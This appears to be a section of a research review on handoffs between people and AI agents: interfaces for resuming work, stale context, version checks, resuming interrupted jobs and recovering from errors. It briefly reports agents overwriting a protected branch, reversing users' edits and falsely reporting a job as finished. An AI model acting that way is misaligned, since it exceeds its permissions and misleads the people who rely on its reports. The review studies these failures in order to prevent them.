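*AgentLens* (2026) is about when and how a phone agent should show its work. The agent runs in the background and, when it needs to communicate, displays the whole app, part of it, or a newly generated screen, depending on the task. In a controlled study with 21 participants, 86% preferred AgentLens, and it had the highest ratings for usability and intention to adopt. People's preferences matter because a handoff screen is no use if they switch it off, but preferences don't show what people understood.

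*Calm Agent* (Jin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for people who give an agent only a few seconds of attention at a time. Users can delegate a goal in words, adjust something with a button, or check the task's status. All three actions use one persistent record of the goal, limits, current state, available actions and history, so a returning user doesn't have to reconstruct the task from a conversation. In the prototype, Orvlet, each task shrinks to a small label at the edge of the screen.

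Two of the proposals address problems from earlier sections. The first is that a button should keep the same effect throughout a task, and the interface should show when an action is no longer available instead of silently changing what the button does. This would prevent some mode confusion. The second is that the interface should show the current state as unknown when the agent can't establish it. The shop's manager needed this for her two uncertain refunds.

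Jin and colleagues haven't tested the design with users, and their examples are mostly harmless, such as playing music or running a timer. Orvlet's labels become half-transparent after three seconds if nothing needs attention. That suits music, but a label for an unconfirmed payment should probably stay visible. They leave some problems open, including how strongly an agent should ask for attention, especially when several tasks need it at once.

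| System | What it preserves for the person | What the researchers measured | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sidekick | The agent's recent actions, in a narrated replay | Scores, errors, monitoring and ratings (30 people) | About half as many errors as with chat, with no significant increase in monitoring |
| TaskVM | Desired, protected and observed facts, and what can be undone | Interventions, factual questions, confidence and ratings (37 people) | More felt control and equally many successful interventions, with too few answers to judge understanding |
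| Morae | The person's own choices | Tasks completed, matching choices, time and ratings (10 people) | More completed tasks and matching choices, but slower work |
| AgentLens | A view of the app when the agent needs to communicate | Preference, usability and intention to adopt (21 people) | 86% preferred it |
| Calm Agent | A lasting record of the task, with stable controls | Nothing yet | A design and a prototype |

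None of these results shows whether someone can come back after a long absence and finish a job that the agent can't continue.

### A test of a real takeover

The handoff-note experiment proposed earlier, in which people take over interrupted work with simulated payments, could be extended to test this. It would need a real absence and a way to tell people who understand the work from those who are only following good instructions.

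Each participant would give an agent the shop's refund job, approve its plan and do unrelated work for 40 minutes. The software would replay one saved run up to the point where the agent stops for good, so everyone takes over the same situation. From then on, the payment system would respond to whatever the participant does. This would keep the main advantage of TaskVM's recordings but let mistakes have consequences.

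When participants returned, they would get one of three interfaces at random: the raw log, a written note, or the same note with a replay and TaskVM's columns. A fourth group would do the first 40 minutes of the job by hand and then continue, to show how well people perform when they haven't lost track of the work.

Before starting work, half of each group would answer factual questions with the screen on, rate their confidence in each answer, and predict what the agent would have done next. The other half would start work immediately. A question such as "Which refunds are uncertain?" may prompt people to look for something they would otherwise have missed, so comparing the halves would show how much the questions themselves help.

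The main result would be the share of participants who pay every customer exactly once. The researchers would also record the time from each participant's return to their first correct action, so that reading time is included. If they use several versions of the job, they should pair each version equally often with each interface and report the results for each version separately. This would reveal any pattern like the one that makes TaskVM's success rates hard to interpret.

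The study would have to be much larger than the existing ones. Suppose half the participants succeed with the written note and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 65%. With the usual threshold for statistical significance, the number of people they need for each interface is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.15² ≈ 170.

The test would end with a problem that no screen covers. After the participant has finished, customer 18 writes that she has received £60 instead of £30. A participant who knows why her refund was uncertain can work out that the first request may have gone through late, and can check whether somebody sent a second one without the original key. Someone who only pressed the recommended buttons probably won't know where to start.

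If people with the richer interface answer more questions correctly, pay more customers correctly and deal better with customer 18, the interface has restored useful understanding. If they know more but make just as many mistakes, something else, such as a confusing payment screen, is holding them back. They might also make fewer mistakes without understanding more, perhaps because the interface offers only a safe way to resend a refund. The shop would still be better off with that interface, but someone else would need to answer customer 18.

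## How does the agent catch up when the person hands control back?

When a person finishes her part of a job and tells the agent to carry on, the agent's information is out of date. The tenant rang the electricity company because it would only speak to the account holder. During the call she moved the end of her contract from the 30th to the 2nd, so that the cleaner would have power on the 1st. The agent's record still has the 30th, and its plan to ask the cleaner to come before the power went off no longer makes sense.

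She may have changed her mind about other things too. Suppose a friend offered to lend her a van, so she cancelled the one from Bright.

### What the agent can find out by looking

| What changed | Can the agent detect it? | What the tenant has to add |
|---|---|---|
| The electricity contract ends on the 2nd | Yes, in her online account | Nothing |
| Bright's booking has gone | Yes, but it can't see the reason | A friend is lending her a van |
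| She promised the landlord on the phone to return the keys by noon | No | The new time |
| She wants to spend less on the move | No | The new limit |

The van is the most dangerous of these, because an agent that still has "book a van" on its list may see that the booking is missing and book another.

An agent may miss even a change it could detect if it relies on what it read earlier. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, give the example of an agent that read a shop's settings when free shipping started at 100. Somebody then lowered the threshold to 50 without the agent seeing the change. When asked about an order of 60, the agent answered that the order didn't qualify.

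An experiment tested the problem with 40 questions that an agent had to answer from files. The agent first read a file containing a false fact, and the software corrected the file immediately after. Three models each answered all 40 questions under four conditions.

| What the software did after the correction | Correct answers out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 to 24 |
| Told the agent that the file had changed | 23 to 31 |
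| Made the agent look at the old and new text side by side | 31 to 38 |
| Replaced the old text in the agent's working memory, or removed it and made the agent read the file again | 40 |

A notice helped mainly when it led the agent to reread the file. One model answered correctly in 17 of the 18 cases where it did so, but in only 6 of the other 22. The perfect scores in the last row come from a narrow test in which every change was made to a local file through one editing tool. The method also doesn't correct plans or summaries based on the old text, so the tenant's agent could have the right date for the electricity and still ask the cleaner to come early.

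An agent may also notice a difference and draw the wrong conclusion. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) gave two coding agents a file of project rules that no longer matched the code. Without special instructions about the mismatch, the agents followed the outdated file in 649 of 720 choices. Claude Code reported the conflict in 79 of 80 runs, yet 86% of its choices still matched the file. In one reply, it said the existing code broke the rules.

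That is understandable, since people write such files for agents to follow, and the agent can't tell from the files which side is out of date. But at a handback, the original request may mislead the agent just as the outdated file did. The agent could treat the tenant's cancellation as a mistake because her request included a van. If it finds such a conflict, it should ask her before acting.

### A safe handback, step by step

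1. The agent rereads everything its next steps depend on, including whether its logins still work and whether any uncertain outcomes have become clear.
2. It compares what it finds with the last version it knew.
3. It marks the differences that affect its plan, without undoing any of them.
4. It restates the goal and limits, and asks about any conflicts.
5. The person corrects or confirms this, and control passes back to the agent.
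6. The agent drops plans based on old facts, makes new ones and resumes.

After the call, the fourth step might produce this message:

> You are moving out on the 2nd. The electricity now ends that day, so the cleaner can come on the 1st as arranged. Bright's booking has gone. Do you still need a van?

Nobody has tested the whole procedure with people, but existing systems do parts of it. *CoAgent* (2026) describes two ways to keep information consistent in handoffs between agents. The next agent either inherits a fully updated working memory or starts with an empty one and rereads everything. After a person's turn, nobody has updated the agent's memory, so rereading is safer. The agent should still keep its instructions and the reasons for earlier decisions, because it can't get those from a website.

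Rereading can be quick. *StagedWorkspace* (2026) calculates a short fingerprint from each file's contents. If the fingerprint has changed, the software labels anything it extracted from the old file as stale until it refreshes that material. The agent should also recheck what it is allowed to do. *StateWise* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent whose notes list a branch (a separate line of work on a program) as unprotected, although the branch has become protected by the time the agent overwrites it.

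Version numbers can stop an agent from overwriting a person's correction. Suppose the tenant and her agent keep the moving plan in one shared file. The agent read version 7 before she took over, and now it is about to add a date for the post redirection.

| Event | Without a version check | With a version check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the plan | Version 7: electricity ends on the 30th | Version 7: electricity ends on the 30th |
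| The tenant corrects it | Version 8: electricity ends on the 2nd | Version 8: electricity ends on the 2nd |
| The agent adds the post to its old copy and saves it | Version 9: electricity ends on the **30th**, post starts on the 2nd | The software refuses, because the agent's copy is based on version 7 |
| The agent rereads the plan and saves again | – | Version 9: electricity ends on the **2nd**, post starts on the 2nd |

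In STORM, a system for teams of agents described in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026), an agent saving a file must include the version number it expects to replace. If the number is wrong, the agent gets the current text, the changes since it last read the file, and a list of other files it relied on that have changed. The same check would protect a person's edits, as long as those edits also raise the version number.

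Rereading the plan just before saving would usually avoid the mistake too, but a version check doesn't depend on the agent remembering to reread it.

A strict version check can also stop harmless work. If the tenant had corrected only the spelling of her landlord's name, the software would still have refused the agent's first attempt to save. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) compares three kinds of check: whether anything has changed, whether anything the agent read has changed, and whether the condition behind the action still holds. For example, before the agent asks the cleaner to come early, it could check that the electricity still ends before the 1st. A check like this would interrupt the work less often, but somebody has to identify the right condition for each action.

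### When the person and the agent work at the same time

The procedure assumes that one party stops before the other starts, but people also step in while an agent is still working. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* with professional designers using Figma, a program for designing websites and apps. The agent's work appeared step by step on the same canvas the designers were using.

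In the first study, with 10 designers, the agent couldn't tell their changes from its own. It sometimes reversed or misunderstood their edits, and designers who experienced this avoided stepping in again. The researchers then built CLEO, an agent that records who made each change and updates its plan only when the person's actions conflict with the plan or suggest a new direction.

Twelve designers used CLEO to make part of a web portfolio and a page for a start-up. On the second day of the study, they watched recordings of their sessions and explained what they had done. The researchers analysed 255 turns, each covering the agent's work on one request.

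| What the designer did | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| Watched the agent | 70.2% |
| Left it alone and did other work | 69.4% |
| Worked on the design at the same time | 33.7% |
| Gave it new instructions or another task | 26.7% |
| Stopped it | 7.1% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because designers often did several of these things in one turn. They tended to watch the agent when they didn't yet know what it could do, and to leave it alone when their own work was clearly more important.

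Designers stepped in because a result was poor (15.3% of turns), they had an idea for a new task (15.3%), they wanted to see or use a result sooner (14.5%), or the agent had misunderstood the task (10.6%). Less often, they wanted to work on fine details (9.8%) or the unfinished design gave them an idea (4.3%). They edited the design themselves when showing the agent what they wanted was easier than explaining it. Some left mistakes alone because they were busy and correcting the agent felt like a burden.

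Similar edits could have different purposes. A designer who changed a button might want only that button changed, or might be showing the agent how to change all of them. Other designers finished a task on the agent's list, which the agent then needed to cross off, or copied its unfinished work to develop separately. Comparing two versions shows what changed but not what the designer wanted the agent to do about it.

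The study was small and didn't compare CLEO directly with the earlier agent, so it can't show how much the tracking helped. It is better evidence of why people step in, at least among designers, who can see at a glance what the agent is making. The tenant would find it harder to follow an agent that is emailing a van company.

### A shared work environment

CrabOS, an operating system proposed by Yang and Ma, would give the agent a record of what the person did. It would keep the work as text that both can edit, and it would also record what the person currently has open. For example, when the person turns a page in a PDF viewer, the viewer would write the new page number to a file that the agent can read.

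Every action in CrabOS goes through the same entry point, whether a person or an agent takes it. The system identifies who is acting, checks their permissions, asks the user for approval if necessary, and carries out the action. If the system saves these requests, an agent can read them when it returns to a task. The tenant's agent could then see that she had cancelled the van herself, but the saved requests would not show her friend's offer or her phone call.

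Yang and Ma have built CrabOS, but their evidence consists of case studies that compare its design with those of other agent systems. They don't report a trial with users or measure whether handoffs become faster or more accurate. Existing programs need at least a new interface to work in CrabOS, so most people's work would initially be outside it.

### Finishing only what remains

An agent with up-to-date information can still repeat finished work or leave something out. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Restart*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to pay an invoice and send the receipt. The user confirms which invoice to pay, the payment goes through, and then another model takes over. If the new model starts over, it may pay twice, but if it treats the payment as the end of the job, it won't send the receipt.

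Their method has four steps:

1. Before the new model proposes anything, software lists what is already settled and what remains to be done. Nobody can change this list during the handoff.
2. The new model plans all the remaining work, using a copy of the environment where possible.
3. The software checks the whole plan against the list before the model may change anything real.
4. The job counts as finished only when replies from the real services confirm every remaining item.

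The software has to check the whole plan because checking one action at a time can catch a second payment but not a missing receipt.

Deng and colleagues tested the method in five environments, with a cheaper model starting each job and a stronger one taking over when needed. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 together averaged 70.8% at about 35% of the cost of using GPT-5.5 alone, which averaged 69.6%. Another pair of OpenAI models gave a similar result at 22% of the cost. When Claude Haiku 4.5 started the jobs, the score was 5 points lower than with the stronger model alone, so the result also depends on the quality of the earlier work.

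For the first pair, the average score was 58.9% when the stronger model simply took over. Adding the list raised it to 62.1%, then planning all the remaining work raised it to 65.4%, and the final checks raised it to 70.8%. An accurate list of what remains accounted for only part of the improvement.

The list can also be incomplete. In an audit, it included 62 of the 68 lasting changes that the jobs still required. The six it missed were only implied by the request, and two of these omissions led to a false report that the job was finished.

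The experiments covered handoffs between models. A person's turn would be harder to handle because the software builds its list from the agent's history and confirmations from services, which don't include the tenant's phone call. The software also keeps earlier choices without asking whether the user still wants them, so if she had confirmed Bright's van before cancelling it, the software might still treat that choice as settled. It would need to make a new list after her turn and show it to her.

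### Noticing an error and repairing it

The work that comes back may also contain a mistake. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can recover from errors in long computer tasks that often involve several programs. They collected 619 failed runs by six agents and identified the mistake that caused each failure. They then recreated the situation at up to six points in each run, from immediately after the mistake to 25 steps later, which gave 2,250 starting points across 100 tasks. Each agent continued from its own failed runs without being warned that something was wrong.

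No agent noticed more than 44.0% of the errors at any distance from the mistake, and none completed more than 25.5% of the tasks in three attempts. The agent that noticed the most errors did not repair the most.

| Agent and starting point | Errors noticed | Tasks completed in three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 5 steps after the mistake | 44.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT 5.5, 20 steps after the mistake | 16.2% | 25.5% |

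Averaged over the six agents, individual runs succeeded 15.6% of the time when the agent noticed the error and 12.2% when it didn't. Agents often identified a problem but left the wrong data in place or corrected only some of its consequences. An agent counted as noticing an error only if it explicitly said something was wrong, so some may have repaired an error without mentioning it.

These results don't show how often agents fail in ordinary work, because every starting point came from a task the agent had already failed. GPT 5.5 completed 85.0% of the shorter tasks that these longer ones were built from when it had three attempts from the beginning. The errors were also the agents' own, and an agent might check more carefully if it knew that a person had just been working. Newer models may also do better.

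After training on 8,577 successful recoveries, one smaller model detected 35.2% of errors on average, up from 19.9%. But when it started immediately after the mistake, it completed only 4.7% of tasks, up from 1.2%.

To create the training examples, the researchers gave the model hints. They first identified the wrong step and, if needed, added the conflicting evidence and the data that step had affected. A person handing work back can give the same information. If the tenant finds that the agent used the wrong moving date, she can tell the agent that the email to the landlord has the wrong date too. The benchmark didn't test whether such a warning would help.

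### Passwords and the missing record

Some products deliberately don't record what the user does during a takeover. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes a product, since withdrawn, that took no screenshots while the user controlled its browser. This protected passwords, but the agent missed anything else the user did. Afterwards it tried to continue from the earlier state of the task, and sometimes had to set up the run again or ask the user to take over again.

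According to Microsoft's *Browse with Copilot*, Copilot similarly takes no screenshots from when the user stops a task until she restarts it. Copilot doesn't save payment details she enters herself, although Microsoft's Edge browser may.

ChatGPT Work, the successor to ChatGPT agent, has a more limited way to protect passwords. Its cloud browser, which runs on a computer at OpenAI, got a separate sign-in form on 25 August 2026, Notebookcheck reports. According to MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, the agent pauses while the user signs in, and her password goes directly to the browser, not to the model. If she only enters a password, the agent has little to catch up on. But the browser stays signed in afterwards, so the agent may keep access to the account longer than she expects.

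OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* also describes the opposite approach, Computer History, which can help ChatGPT recall the user's earlier work in apps and websites she has chosen. It is off by default. A record like this could show that the tenant cancelled her van, but it might also include private messages from the same app.

A product could avoid most of this conflict by comparing the relevant pages before and after the takeover instead of recording the takeover. The agent would see a new delivery address without watching the user type her card number. She should be able to remove items from the comparison before the agent receives it, because a page may show private details such as her bank balance.

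She still has to explain what the agent can't see. A minimal account could answer four questions:

- What did you change, including by phone or in person?
- What did you leave unfinished?
- What should the agent leave alone?
- Have the goal or the limits changed?

The tenant's answer could be short:

> I rang the electricity company, and the contract now ends on the 2nd. I cancelled Bright because a friend is lending me a van, so please don't book another. I started the post redirection form but haven't sent it. The landlord needs the keys by noon on the 2nd. Please don't spend more than another £50.

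The note leaves out passwords and any details of the call that the agent doesn't need. The agent could draft the parts it can detect, leaving her to correct them and add the rest. It should also check what she wrote where possible, because people make mistakes too. For example, if the electricity company's website still shows the 30th, the company may not have processed her request yet. The agent should tell her, so that she can ring again before the cleaner arrives at a flat without power.
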